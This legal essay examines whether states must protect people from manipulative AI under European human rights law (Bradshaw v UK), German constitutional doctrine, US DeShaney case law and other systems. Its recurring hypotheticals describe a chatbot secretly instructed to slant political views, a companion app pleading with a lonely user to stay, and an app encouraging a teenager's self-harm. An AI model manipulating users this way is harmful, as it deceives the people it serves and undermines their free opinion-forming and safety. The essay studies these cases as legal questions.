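Adults who knowingly take a risk can expect less protection, and the government will argue that the lonely man could have closed the app. In Brincat and Others v. Malta (2014), shipyard workers complained about asbestos, and the government replied that anyone in such a workplace would have known the hazards. The judges pointed out that the government had also claimed to have been unaware of them for years. Similarly, a government that argues everyone knows chatbots are built to keep people talking will find it hard to claim that its own regulators didn't know.

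### The Council of Europe's Handbook

The Council of Europe's 2026 Handbook is the closest thing to official guidance on how these tests apply to AI. A drafting group prepared it over five meetings between September 2024 and October 2025, according to the Council's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* web page.

Its drafters acknowledge that the European Court "has yet to directly address AI", although it has dealt with technologies that include AI. They cite Glukhin v. Russia (2023), in which the police used facial recognition against a peaceful protester. That case concerned a state's own use of AI, so it gives a claimant little guidance on protection from companies.

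The drafters write that positive obligations "may require" states to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, where necessary, and to consider measures against them. States may also have to inform the public about dangerous business activities, a duty the Court developed in cases about industrial hazards. The drafters expect states to have some discretion in how they regulate AI companies, but think serious risks to human rights could narrow it considerably. They concede that proving an effect on elections may require counterfactual analysis that national courts are not equipped to do, especially where the harm is diffuse.

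In one passage they go further and write that states are obliged to protect people through mandatory human rights due diligence, which means requiring companies to look for and deal with the harm they may cause. They cite no judgment for this, and none of the cases above imposed such a requirement. A claimant can quote the passage, but her opponent will ask for its legal basis.

The Handbook does not bind the European Court, which alone interprets the Convention with authority, and its drafters say they are not predicting how any case will end. It could still matter as evidence of what governments knew. In K.U., the judges held that the criminal uses of the internet were well known by 1999, and they referred to the Council of Europe's own work on computer crime, including non-binding recommendations from 1989 and 1995. Governments have had the Handbook since January 2026 and the ministers'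 declaration on manipulative algorithms since 2019, so a government that never assessed the risk may have to explain why to the Court.

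## Claims about elections: Bradshaw v United Kingdom

The closest any judgment has come to addressing mass manipulation is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Three members of parliament complained that the United Kingdom had neither investigated Russian influence campaigns nor passed adequate laws against them. On 22 July 2025, seven judges unanimously found no violation, but they accepted for the first time that a state may have to protect its voters from foreign interference in what they read and hear before a vote.

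### What the MPs complained about

The MPs relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention. It obliges states to hold regular, free and secret elections for the legislature, in conditions that secure "the free expression of the opinion of the people".

Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith won their seats in the December 2019 general election. By then, two parliamentary committees had looked into Russian interference. One published its findings in February 2019 after an eighteen-month inquiry into disinformation. The other, which oversees the intelligence agencies, sent the Prime Minister its report in October 2019, but the report was not published until July 2020. The second committee wrote that the government appeared not to have seen or sought evidence of successful interference. The government later accepted that Russian actors had "almost certain[ly]" tried to interfere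 in the 2019 election by spreading leaked official documents online.

The Prime Minister still refused to order an independent investigation, and the MPs asked the High Court to review that refusal. They also listed five gaps in the law. No body had legal responsibility for stopping foreign interference, online political advertisements did not have to show who had paid for them, and social media companies had no duty to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. The UK also had no ban on foreign donations and no register of foreign agents. The High Court refused permission for the case to proceed, partly because the UK's Human Rights Act does not treat a failure to legislate as an unlawful act. The Court of Appeal also ruled against the MPs, and they applied to Strasbourg in March 2022.

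### The "very essence" of the right to vote

In most earlier cases where the European Court found a breach of Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, the state had stopped someone from voting or standing, broken its own electoral law, or offered no fair way to challenge a result. The UK government argued that the MPs wanted to add a new and far-reaching category. The judges replied that the article also gives people a more general right to benefit from free elections, which covers the circulation of political opinions and information before a vote.

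The judges then set a high threshold. The article "may require" protective measures if there is a real risk that interference by a hostile state will curtail voters' rights so far as to impair their "very essence". The state must keep those measures under review.

The judges did not define when influence impairs the essence of the right. The government had argued that nobody was kept from voting, every vote was counted, and no single false story was likely to change anyone's choice. The judges did not require the MPs to prove that the result had changed. They adopted a warning from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, that manipulative and false information may leave voters "seriously encumbered in their decisions". This may be the most useful passage in the judgment for anyone worried about AI, because it covers harm to how people decide, even if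 they can all vote. But a hidden line about basic income might move the whole vote by a quarter of a point, and it is hard to see that impairing the essence of anyone's right.

The MPs also argued that the state had a duty to investigate, as it does after a suspicious death. The judges found no such freestanding duty, because investigations into killings or abuse exist to identify and punish whoever harmed a particular person, whereas an inquiry into election interference helps the state decide what protection it needs. A "flagrant failure" to investigate credible allegations could still count against a state if it left the state unable to protect voters. This would help the chatbot user if a whistleblower had published the hidden instruction and the regulator had ignored it, but not if the instruction had stayed secret, as intended, and nobody had made an allegation.

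In principle, anyone entitled to vote or stand for election could be a victim, but an applicant must bring "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the essence of the right is likely to suffer. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), voters in Dimitras v. Greece (2017) who could not see opinion polls for two weeks before an election were not affected directly enough to complain. In Bradshaw, the judges accepted that the interference was intense enough that it could threaten the essence of the right. Whether it actually did also depended on the UK's defences, so they examined those before deciding on victim status, and then found that they did not need to decide it.

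Pentney (2026), in *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, argues that future claimants may be unable to meet this evidence threshold, while states can comply fairly easily. The MPs showed sufficiently intense interference without measuring its effect on any voter, but they could rely on two parliamentary inquiries and a government admission. The user of a secretly steered chatbot will rarely have comparable evidence. Pentney's argument is therefore more likely to hold where the state has investigated less.

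### Permission to act early and a duty not to stay passive

The judges gave states a lot of freedom, partly because nobody could say how far influence campaigns change votes. The intelligence committee had called the effect "difficult – if not impossible – to assess" and had not tried to assess it. The judges also recalled a Latvian case about parties that had overspent on advertising. The Court had thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to link the overspending to the votes those parties won. Experiments with chatbots now give better figures for average shifts in opinion, but they do not show what happened in any particular election.

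The judgment permits states to act despite this uncertainty. The judges wrote that states need not wait until a threat to democracy is "sufficiently established and imminent". A parliament could cite this to justify banning undisclosed political instructions in chatbots before anyone had shown that they affected a vote. The ban would still have to respect freedom of expression.

A little later the judges wrote that states "should not remain passive" once they have evidence that their democracy is in danger. This is closer to a duty, but it arises later than the permission to act without waiting, which does not oblige a state to act early. Even when there is evidence of a threat, a state is in breach only if its failure is grave enough to impair the essence of the right.

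The wording is confusing because the judges took "established" and "imminent" from Refah Partisi v. Turkey (2003), a case about the dissolution of a political party. The Court accepted there that a state could act before a party carried out its plans if the danger was already sufficiently established and imminent. In Bradshaw, the same words describe a stage that the state need not wait for. But according to the official summary at the top of the judgment, the duty not to stay passive applies to an established and imminent threat. That summary does not bind the Court, and a lawyer for the voter should quote the paragraph in the judgment, which requires only evidence of a threat.

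States also have a wide margin of appreciation in choosing their response. The judges found international agreement that election interference is serious, but no clear consensus on what states must do about it beyond cooperating with each other and with social media companies. They warned against hasty reactions and noted the "very fine line" between tackling disinformation and censorship.

### Why the United Kingdom won

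The judges acknowledged shortcomings in the government's initial response. But they described the two committees' inquiries as thorough and independent, and noted that the MPs had not told the court what further investigation they wanted. They then considered three new Acts of Parliament.

- The Elections Act 2022 limited campaign spending by outside groups to those based in the UK and eligible overseas voters, and required online campaign material to name its promoter.
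- The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference and a register for foreign influence.
- The Online Safety Act 2023 put technology companies under an independent regulator and covered disinformation that is illegal or harmful to children.

The government had also set up a unit to monitor disinformation and a task force on defending democracy. The MPs called all this "too little, too late". The judges thought the measures appeared to address the points in the original court case, and that any remaining failings were not grave enough to impair the essence of the right.

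All three Acts became law after the MPs had applied to Strasbourg. In K.U. v. Finland, Finland lost despite passing a later law, probably because the boy had already been harmed and the old law gave him no remedy. The MPs were complaining about a continuing risk, so the judges could take the new Acts into account. A voter who complains in general terms that her country has no rules on chatbots may likewise lose her case if it prompts parliament to pass them before the court rules.

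The judges did not examine whether the Acts worked. *Briefing on the Elections Bill*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticises the Online Safety Act for leaving out the harm that disinformation does to democracy. It adds that the foreign interference offence is hard to enforce and that the National Security Act did nothing about political deepfakes made in the UK. None of the three Acts seems designed for an AI assistant that a British company has quietly slanted. The government has kept looking at related problems, including foreign money in politics, the subject of its independent *Rycroft Review* (2026). This would help it argue that it is keeping its defences under review, as the judges require.

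### Judge Jakab's separate opinion

Judge András Jakab agreed with the result but wanted clearer standards. He divided possible responses to foreign interference into those the Convention prohibits, such as Russian-style "foreign agent" laws, those it permits if they are proportionate, and those it requires. He thought some of the UK's steps, which the majority treated as good examples, might be required, and he urged the Court to say which.

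He also suggested reforms for social media. Users should be able to tell whether a post comes from a named person, someone using a pseudonym, a company or a bot, and to filter their feeds accordingly. By default they should see only posts from accounts they follow and clearly marked advertisements. Platforms could delay most posts by a few hours to slow the spread of falsehoods, and states should consider banning political advertisements aimed at narrow groups of voters. Researchers should have a legal right to access platforms' data.

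His last proposal concerns AI directly. Citing reports that Russia seeds chatbots with lies, he wrote that states need to make chatbot providers take special precautions against disinformation campaigns. That proposal addresses companies that fail to stop outsiders from corrupting their chatbots, whereas the voter complains that the company added the slant itself. A provider could filter out all Russian propaganda and still instruct its assistant to argue against basic income.

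Jakab's opinion is not entirely consistent about how much of this is obligatory. He describes the labelling of users as a positive obligation under Article 10, but concludes that none of his specific solutions follows directly from the Convention. He does find that the Convention requires states to weigh such options carefully in a transparent process and to update the rules at regular intervals. This duty may be the most realistic thing for a claimant to invoke, because she would have to show only that her government never considered a rule on system prompts, not that one such rule is the only lawful choice. But Jakab was one of seven judges, and no other judge joined his opinion.

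### Companies without a hostile state behind them

If a hostile government paid the company to add the line about basic income, or ran thousands of AI accounts to spread the same argument, the voter could rely on Bradshaw directly, though she would still have to meet the threshold. If the company acted alone, she would need the court to extend the judgment, because the test refers to interference "by a hostile State".

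The MPs had argued that there is no principled difference between threats from home and from abroad. The judges noted that non-state actors have also used disinformation as a weapon. They relied on the principle that rights must be practical and effective, which does not depend on who causes the harm, but went no further. De Naeyer (2026), in *The Bradshaw Show*, points out that the case also left open what a state must do when the disinformation comes from domestic politicians or the government itself. Jakab thinks defences could and should be stronger when the country behind the interference is less democratic, which implies weaker defences against a company based in a democracy.

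The best authority on influence from inside a country is Communist Party of Russia and Others v. Russia (2012). Two parties and six opposition candidates complained that the five nationwide television channels had favoured the ruling party in the 2003 parliamentary election, although Russian law required the channels to be neutral. The judges held that the state had a duty to intervene to open up the media to different viewpoints, but they ruled for Russia because it had guaranteed the opposition some visibility on television. This probably did not give the parties real equality, but it was enough given the discretion allowed to the state.

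The voter could argue that an assistant used by millions is today's equivalent of a national channel. Two cases about broadcasting in Moldova suggest when this argument might succeed. The European Court of Human Rights' *Defending media pluralism and the democratic process in challenging times* (2026), a background paper for a seminar of judges, summarises both. In NIT v. the Republic of Moldova (2022), the Court accepted that real diversity among broadcasters can make up for a lack of balance within one of them. If the voter can choose among several assistants with different leanings, a government can argue that this choice makes up for the slant of any one assistant. In Manole and Others v. Moldova (2009), the Court warned against letting a powerful economic or political group dominate broadcasting. The voter's argument therefore becomes stronger as one assistant takes over the market,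 or if several companies give their assistants the same slant.

The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, guidance on AI in elections, goes further than the case-law. It calls for rules that stop online platforms' AI systems from favouring one party or candidate over another, and for voters to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. These rules might still miss the hidden line, which names no party but would help any party that opposes basic income.

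### Referendums, presidents and ordinary weeks

Suppose the country held a referendum on basic income, and the company added its line a month before. The line could do the most damage then, but Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 would probably not apply. It protects the choice of the legislature, which generally excludes referendums and municipal elections but includes elections to the European Parliament and to regional assemblies with real law-making powers. The MPs nearly lost on this point because the committees' reports mainly concerned the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The judges let the case proceed because the threat was continuing and there was also evidence about the 2019 general election.

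Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 covers presidential elections only if the president has substantial power to make or block laws, and the European Court has never applied this exception. On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing intelligence information that voters had been manipulated through the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, and that the campaign had used undeclared funds. Călin Georgescu, who had led that round, complained to the European Court. De Naeyer reports that it rejected his complaint because the article covers legislative elections.

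Georgescu's complaint was also the reverse of the voter's, because he objected that the state had done too much. A ruling on the merits would have tested how far a state may go to protect voters, without settling how far it must go. In an urgent report on annulments, the Venice Commission accepted that outside influence can be as harmful as cheating by candidates. But it doubted that the content of a candidate's campaign messages could justify an annulment, and said that judges must not rely solely on classified intelligence.

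The Court's case-law on parliamentary elections makes annulment an awkward response to persuasion by AI. In Riza and Others v. Bulgaria (2015), it held that authorities may invalidate a ballot only if they genuinely cannot establish what the voters wanted. That test suits cases of lost or forged ballot papers. If a chatbot has changed people's minds, the count may still accurately record what they wanted on the day, and the complaint is about how they came to want it.

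Bradshaw also offers little protection between elections. The judges extended the article to information circulating in the period before a vote, without saying how long that period lasts. An assistant that slants conversations about welfare for years, and stops when the campaign begins, might never be covered. The voter would then have to rely on Articles 8, 9 and 10. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is less tied to election periods. Its Article 5(2) requires states to adopt or maintain measures that seek to protect their democratic processes where AI is involved, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". But the measures need only "seek" to do this, and the voter cannot ask the European Court to enforce the treaty.

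### What has happened to the judgment since

Panopticon's *Russian bots and the expansion of human rights law to keep pace* (2025) records that the MPs asked in October 2025 for the case to be referred to the Grand Chamber, the European Court's highest formation. De Naeyer reports that the Court refused shortly before its winter break, which made the judgment final.

Few similar judgments have followed Bradshaw. The European Court of Human Rights added a part on foreign interference to its guide, based on Bradshaw alone. The Court's web page *Article 3 of Protocol No. 1* lists the later judgments selected for the guide, up to October 2026, which concern a prisoner's right to vote in Britain, an empty parliamentary seat in Cyprus and the format of a television debate in Spain. The seminar paper for judges cites Bradshaw for the general proposition that disinformation can threaten democracy,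 which governments rarely dispute. No later Strasbourg judgment is known to have used the Bradshaw test to find a state in breach.

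## Claims under national constitutions: Germany, the United States and others

A national constitution can require more of the state than the European Convention on Human Rights does, so a claimant may do better in her own country's courts than at the European Court of Human Rights. Outside Europe, a constitution may require much less. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held since 1975 that the state must protect people's basic rights against violations by other people. The US Supreme Court decided in 1989 that the federal Constitution generally imposes no such duty.

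### How German judges found a duty to protect

German lawyers call this duty the Schutzpflicht, literally "duty to protect". Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, barely mentions it. Article 1 requires all state authorities to respect and protect human dignity, but most of the other rights are worded as limits on government, like those in the Convention.

The court developed the duty in a case about abortion. In 1974 parliament voted to stop punishing abortions in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. The court struck the law down in February 1975, holding that the state had to protect unborn life, even against the pregnant woman. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026), a commentary on a later case, traces the reasoning to the idea that basic rights form an "objective order of values" that the state must help to realise in every area of life, and to the article on dignity, which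 already contains the word "protect".

Two of the eight judges dissented, warning that rights meant to secure freedom would become grounds for restricting it. Anyone who asks a German court to order rules for chatbots will face the same objection, since the rules would restrict companies and perhaps users who like their chatbots as they are.

In the Kalkar decision of 1978, the court applied the duty to a new technology. A farmer had challenged the licence for a fast-breeder reactor near his land, and an administrative court asked the constitutional judges whether the Atomic Energy Act was compatible with the Basic Law. They upheld the Act. They accepted that the state must guard against future risks as well as present harm, but not that it must rule out every risk, since that would forbid almost any use of technology. In their view, people have to live with the small risk that remains once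 experts have excluded accidents as far as is humanly practical.

The judges also held that parliament may have to reconsider a law if unforeseeable developments undermine its original basis. A voter could argue that this has happened to rules on political advertising written for television, now that people ask chatbots about politics.

The court set a minimum standard for state protection in its second abortion judgment, in May 1993. Under the Untermaßverbot, a prohibition on doing too little, the legislature's measures must provide adequate and effective protection and rest on careful fact-finding. The court struck down parts of a new abortion law but accepted its central idea of counselling women in early pregnancy instead of threatening them with prosecution, although in 1975 it had considered criminal penalties necessary. A German court that found a duty to protect people from manipulative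 AI would therefore probably let parliament choose between bans, audits and labels.

### A test that governments usually pass

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach of the state's duty to protect only if the state has taken no protective measures at all, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of their aim. The court explained in its 2021 climate decision that it applies this lenient test because a duty to protect is "essentially unspecified", unlike a right against state interference, which forbids particular conduct. The legislature must therefore decide how to tackle the risk.

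The court had taken this approach even when one man's life was in immediate danger. In October 1977 the Red Army Faction was holding Hanns Martin Schleyer, an employers' leader it had kidnapped, and his son asked the court to order the government to release the prisoners the kidnappers wanted freed. The judges agreed that the state had to protect Schleyer's life but left the government to decide how, and the kidnappers killed him two days later.

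A complainant also has to address all the relevant legislation, rather than just pick out a gap, and explain why it leaves her unprotected before the judges will consider her case. A German voter complaining about the hidden instruction on basic income would have to cover the EU's AI Act, data protection law, consumer law and media law.

A complaint that resembles hers in some ways failed partly because of that requirement. In 2021 the court considered a police power to plant surveillance software on people's devices by exploiting security flaws. The complainants argued that this gave the police a reason to keep quiet about flaws that criminals could also use. According to Frau and Brunner, the court recognised that the state has a specific duty to protect users of IT systems from third parties once it learns of a security flaw. But the court rejected the complaint as inadmissible, partly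 because the complainants had not dealt properly with the existing law.

The decision still helps anyone complaining about AI, because it extended the state's duty to protect beyond life and health to the general right of personality, which the court also uses to protect the confidentiality and integrity of people's devices. If a German regulator discovered the hidden instruction and told nobody, the voter could argue that her case was similar.

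### Why the triage claim succeeded

The most important recent success is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). Eight people with severe disabilities feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out during the pandemic. Parliament had passed many laws to prevent shortages but none on how doctors should choose between patients if one occurred. Doctors relied on non-binding guidelines from professional associations, which could lead them to treat a disability as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive.

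The Basic Law forbids discrimination on grounds of disability, and the judges held that this gives the state a general mandate to protect disabled people from discrimination by others. The mandate becomes a specific duty to act when people are particularly vulnerable, such as when their lives are at risk or they face structural inequality. This duty is weaker where people can reasonably protect themselves. The complainants could not protect themselves from a doctor's decision, their lives were at stake and parliament had done nothing about this danger, so the judges ordered it to act as soon as possible. Parliament could either set criteria for doctors or lay down a procedure.

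The climate complaints that the court decided nine months earlier succeeded only in part. The judges accepted that the state must protect life, health and property from climate change, but they found no breach of that duty. Parliament's Climate Change Act aimed for climate neutrality by 2050 and a cut of at least 55 per cent in emissions by 2030. The judges wrote that a strategy without the goal of neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable, and that merely adapting to a warmer climate would have been completely inadequate. The complainants wanted a strict limit of 1.5°C of warming, but the court replied that, given the scientific uncertainty, parliament could work towards the Paris Agreement's target of well below 2°C, and preferably 1.5°C.

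They won on a different argument. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act lacked sufficient rules for reducing emissions from 2031. It allowed such high emissions until 2030 that the state might later have to restrict almost every kind of freedom. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so the Act had already partly determined those later restrictions. This argument would be hard to make about chatbots. A lonely man may find it harder each year to leave his companion app, but no law commits the state to restricting his freedom later, and most measured effects of AI on opinion fade within months.

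The Ramstein claim, decided in July 2025, failed at an earlier stage. Jones (2025) reports in *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* that two Yemenis had sued over a 2012 American drone strike that killed their relatives. Signals for such strikes passed through a relay station at the US air base in Ramstein, and the German government had raised no objection when the Americans told it of their plans for the station. In 2019 an appeal court in Münster ruled that Germany must satisfy itself that the base's use complied with international law, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed that ruling in 2020.

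Germany's constitutional court held that the country can owe protection even to foreigners abroad whom another state endangers. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reports that this requires a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The Yemen case did not meet these requirements. In judging the danger, the court had to give considerable weight to the German government's view of the law if that view was defensible. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the judges for missing a chance to make the duty enforceable in court.

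In the climate case, a duty existed and parliament had done enough to meet it. In the Ramstein case, no specific duty arose. The triage complainants succeeded because they showed that the state had a specific duty and had taken no measures to meet it. A German complaint about AI would struggle to show the second, because the EU's ban on some manipulative AI applies in Germany. The complainant would have to show that the ban and the rest of the law were manifestly unsuitable or fell significantly short of what the duty required.

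If a companion app encourages a teenager to harm himself, his parent would have the best chance of showing a specific duty, because the boy's life is at risk and he may be unable to protect himself. The lonely man can close the app, which counts against him. The voter cannot guard against an instruction she doesn't know about, but she would have to persuade the court that forming a political opinion freely is as important as the interests it listed in the triage case.

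A successful claim may also achieve little for years. Parliament passed a triage law in December 2022, and doctors challenged it. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court struck the law down because it restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The state still has a duty to protect disabled patients, but the judges suggested that the sixteen federal states, the Länder, may be responsible for regulating triage. Four years after their victory, the complainants had no law protecting them. A ruling on chatbots could run into the same problem, because the Länder are responsible for most media law and the federal parliament for most business law.

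### The duty to secure free opinion-forming

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also developed a state duty to protect the formation of public opinion. Article 5 of the Basic Law guarantees freedom of broadcasting, which the court treats as serving the free formation of opinion. In 1961 the court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a television company under federal control, holding that neither the state nor any one social group may dominate broadcasting. In 1981 it held that lawmakers who allow private broadcasting must pass rules to ensure that the range of opinions in society is expressed. It added that lawmakers could not leave this to the market, even if frequencies were no longer scarce.

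The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) applied this reasoning to the internet when it ruled on complaints against the €17.50 a month that households paid for public broadcasting. The judges upheld most of the system, partly because private broadcasting tends towards concentration and so risks "one-sided influence on the formation of public opinion", against which lawmakers must take precautions. They rejected the argument that the internet had made public broadcasting less necessary, reasoning that platforms use algorithms to tailor content to users' preferences, which reinforces people's existing opinions, and that platforms profit from keeping people on the site.

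The judges wrote this passage to explain why Germany still needs public broadcasters as a counterweight. It could almost describe a companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay, but the judges did not order anyone to regulate algorithms, and citing the passage as if they had would overstate it.

For the voter, the broadcasting cases are still a better model than the protection of life and health. They concern how people form opinions, so she would not have to call a slight shift in her view of basic income an injury. They require precautions before any harm occurs, and they have long required lawmakers to regulate private companies. They also offer an answer to the objection that a government should not decide which influences are improper. In 2014 the court held that politicians and other people close to the state may fill no more than a third of the seats on a public broadcaster's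 supervisory bodies. Lawmakers could apply the same limit to a regulator for AI assistants.

The model has gaps, though. A private conversation between one user and one chatbot is not obviously broadcasting. In 2020 the Länder extended their media law to search engines and social networks, which must now disclose how they select and rank content, but no court had ordered this extension. A duty to secure diversity may also not address the voter's complaint. As with the Moldovan broadcasters, a range of assistants with different leanings might satisfy that duty without her knowing which way her own assistant leans.

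It is also unclear how the voter could bring the issue to court, because the state owes this kind of precaution to the public as a whole. People with complaints about public broadcasting have done so by contesting the broadcasting fee. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports on a woman who refused to pay because she thought the programmes lacked diversity. A Bavarian court held that such failings could never affect the fee. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed and tied the obligation to pay to broadcasters' fulfilment of their mandate, but it required gross deficits over a long period. The voter has no such bill to contest, because nobody pays the state a fee for AI assistants.

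The broadcasting cases are of little help to the lonely man or the teenager, because their complaints are not about public opinion. Both would still have to rely on the protection of health, life or personality.

### The American refusal

From 1982, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received reports that Randy DeShaney was beating his young son Joshua. In January 1983 the county took the boy into temporary custody, then returned him after three days. A caseworker visited every month, noted injuries to Joshua's head and did nothing more. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage.

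Joshua and his mother sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the claim 6–3. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what a state may do and does not guarantee any minimum level of safety. He said its purpose was to protect people from the state, not to make the state protect them from each other. He added that the people of Wisconsin could change their own law if they wanted officials to pay for such failures.

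Rehnquist added that neither the county's knowledge of the danger nor its promises to help created a duty. By contrast, the United Kingdom lost E. and Others, which had broadly similar facts, at the European Court of Human Rights.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, argued that the county had acted. Wisconsin's system sent every report of child abuse to one department, so neighbours, doctors and police officers who made a report assumed that the department would deal with it. In Brennan's view, the state had in effect cut Joshua off from other help. Justice Blackmun, in a separate dissent, accused the majority of drawing a sterile line between action and inaction. If a US state created an AI safety office and told parents to send it their complaints, Brennan's argument would apply to an office that filed them and did nothing, though courts are not bound to follow a dissent.

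Jessica Gonzales tried a different argument in Castle Rock v. Gonzales (2005). She had a court order keeping her estranged husband away from her and their three daughters. One evening in June 1999 he took the girls from outside her house. She contacted the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly that night, but they made no serious effort to find him. At about 3.20 in the morning he drove to the police station and opened fire. Officers shot him dead and found the girls' bodies in his truck.

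Colorado law stated that officers "shall arrest" someone who breaks a restraining order. Gonzales argued that this gave her a right to enforcement, which the Constitution protects as a kind of property. The Supreme Court rejected her argument 7–2. Justice Scalia wrote that the police have always had discretion, even under laws that seem to remove it, and that even a mandatory law would not necessarily give any individual a right to its enforcement. Justice Stevens, dissenting with Justice Ginsburg, replied that Colorado's legislature had passed the law to end police discretion in domestic violence cases.

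Under Castle Rock, a parent would probably have no constitutional claim against a US state regulator that failed to enforce a ban on manipulative companion chatbots, even if the law stated that the regulator "shall" act. She would need a statute that let her sue.

### Custody and danger that the state creates

American courts do recognise two situations in which a state must protect people, and the first is custody. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that prisons must meet inmates' serious medical needs, and in 1982 that states must keep patients in compulsory psychiatric care reasonably safe. Rehnquist explained in DeShaney that a state must look after someone it has restrained so that he cannot look after himself. This did not help Joshua, who was in his father's care when he was injured.

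Most federal appeals courts base the other exception on Rehnquist's remark that Wisconsin had played no part in creating the dangers Joshua faced. They reason that a state is liable if its officials created the danger or made it worse. In Wood v. Ostrander (1989), for example, a state trooper arrested a drunk driver, impounded the car and left the passenger alone at night in a high-crime area, where a man raped her. The appeals court let her claim proceed. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this exception. Courts that accept it generally require an active step by an official and conduct bad enough to "shock the conscience".

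Neither exception fits a private chatbot. The lonely man may feel unable to leave his AI companion, but no official is holding him, and the state did not write the plea that keeps him up at night or introduce him to the app. His complaint is that the state failed to regulate, and under DeShaney a failure to act is not a deprivation. Even if the state had licensed the company, that would probably not be enough, because courts look for an official who put a particular person in danger.

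The exceptions might apply if the state itself supplied the AI. A prison that replaced its psychologists with an AI counsellor would still be responsible for its inmates' serious mental health needs. A public school that sent a suicidal pupil to a chatbot would be harder to sue, because most appeals courts have held that compulsory schooling is not custody. The pupil's family would have to argue that the school had made the danger worse. In O'Keeffe v. Ireland, by contrast, compulsory schooling counted against the state.

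US lawmakers can still protect people from manipulative AI within the limits of the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but under DeShaney, courts cannot order them to do so.

Cheong tries to revive an older idea in American law, Justice Murphy's 1942 statement that freedom to think is "absolute of its own nature", and argues that this freedom could help courts with questions such as compelled speech. But Murphy was writing about government power, and a right that limits only the government would give the voter no claim to protection from a company. Cheong's practical proposals, which do not depend on such a claim, include AI review boards modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, and professional ethics rules for AI developers.

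Simoncini (2026), in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*, attacks the assumption behind DeShaney more directly. Constitutions first limited kings and then, after the Second World War, states and their parliaments. In Simoncini's view, power now comes from controlling the flow of information and matters equally whether its holder is public or private. He therefore wants constitutional protection to begin when engineers design a system. The history partly supports him, since constitutions have responded to new kinds of power before. But they usually did so through new texts, and Rehnquist could reply that Americans have not written one.

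### Other courts that accept a duty

Jessica Gonzales, later Jessica Lenahan, took her case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In 2011 it found that the United States had failed to act with due diligence to protect her and her daughters. The United States does not treat the Commission's findings as binding.

The due diligence standard comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the Latin American and Caribbean states that accept its jurisdiction. Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras (1988) concerned a student who disappeared after armed men kidnapped him in 1981. Because the American Convention on Human Rights obliges states to "ensure" rights as well as respect them, the court held that a state can be responsible for a private person's act if it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the violation or respond to it. The court added that a violation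 does not in itself prove that the state failed to take preventive steps.

The court did not need to rule on private acts to reach its result, because it found that people acting under cover of public authority had carried out the kidnapping. It later applied the standard to killings by private individuals. In the "Cotton Field" case (2009), it found that Mexico had failed three young women in Ciudad Juárez because the police did not search for them promptly after their families reported them missing. Both cases concerned threats to life, so they would help the suicidal teenager's family far more than the voter.

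South Africa's constitution goes further in its text, obliging the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" the rights in it, including the right to bodily and psychological integrity. In Carmichele v. Minister of Safety and Security (2001), Alix Carmichele sought damages after a man awaiting trial for attempted rape attacked her. He was free because the police and prosecutors had not opposed his release, although they had reason to think him dangerous. Lower courts had dismissed her claim, holding that officials owed her no duty.

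In Carmichele, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that judges must develop the ordinary law of damages to reflect the constitution, and sent the case back for trial. It noted that South Africa's constitution points in the opposite direction from the American position in DeShaney. The claimant eventually won. A victim of manipulative AI could use this route to seek compensation under ordinary law, and the constitution's reference to "psychological integrity" fits her complaint. But the officials in Carmichele had information about one dangerous man, and regulators seldom know that much about a chatbot.

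In India, nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held in Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India (2017) that the constitution protects privacy. Justice Chandrachud, writing for four of them, said that privacy includes people's control over intimate decisions and that the state must take all necessary measures to protect it. He also urged the government to create a data protection regime that covers private companies. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023.

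In Millennium Post's *Defending Minds From Algorithms*, two Indian law professors, Krishna Deo Singh Chauhan and Sidharth Chauhan, welcome Puttaswamy as a path towards a right to mental integrity but doubt that it covers AI companions. Lawyers have mostly used it against surveillance and data collection, whereas a companion app can steer a user who has willingly confided in it. They also fear that a right enforceable mainly against the state would not cover private companies, so they want a separate right that binds companies too.

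India's Supreme Court has addressed part of the second concern. In Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh (2023), four of five judges held that the state must actively protect personal liberty, even when the threat comes from a private party. The right to privacy rests largely on the same article of the constitution. An Indian user of a manipulative chatbot could therefore cite Kaushal Kishor for the state's duty and the privacy judgment for the interest it protects, although no Indian court is known to have combined the two in a case about influence on someone's thinking.

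## Keeping protection within freedom of expression

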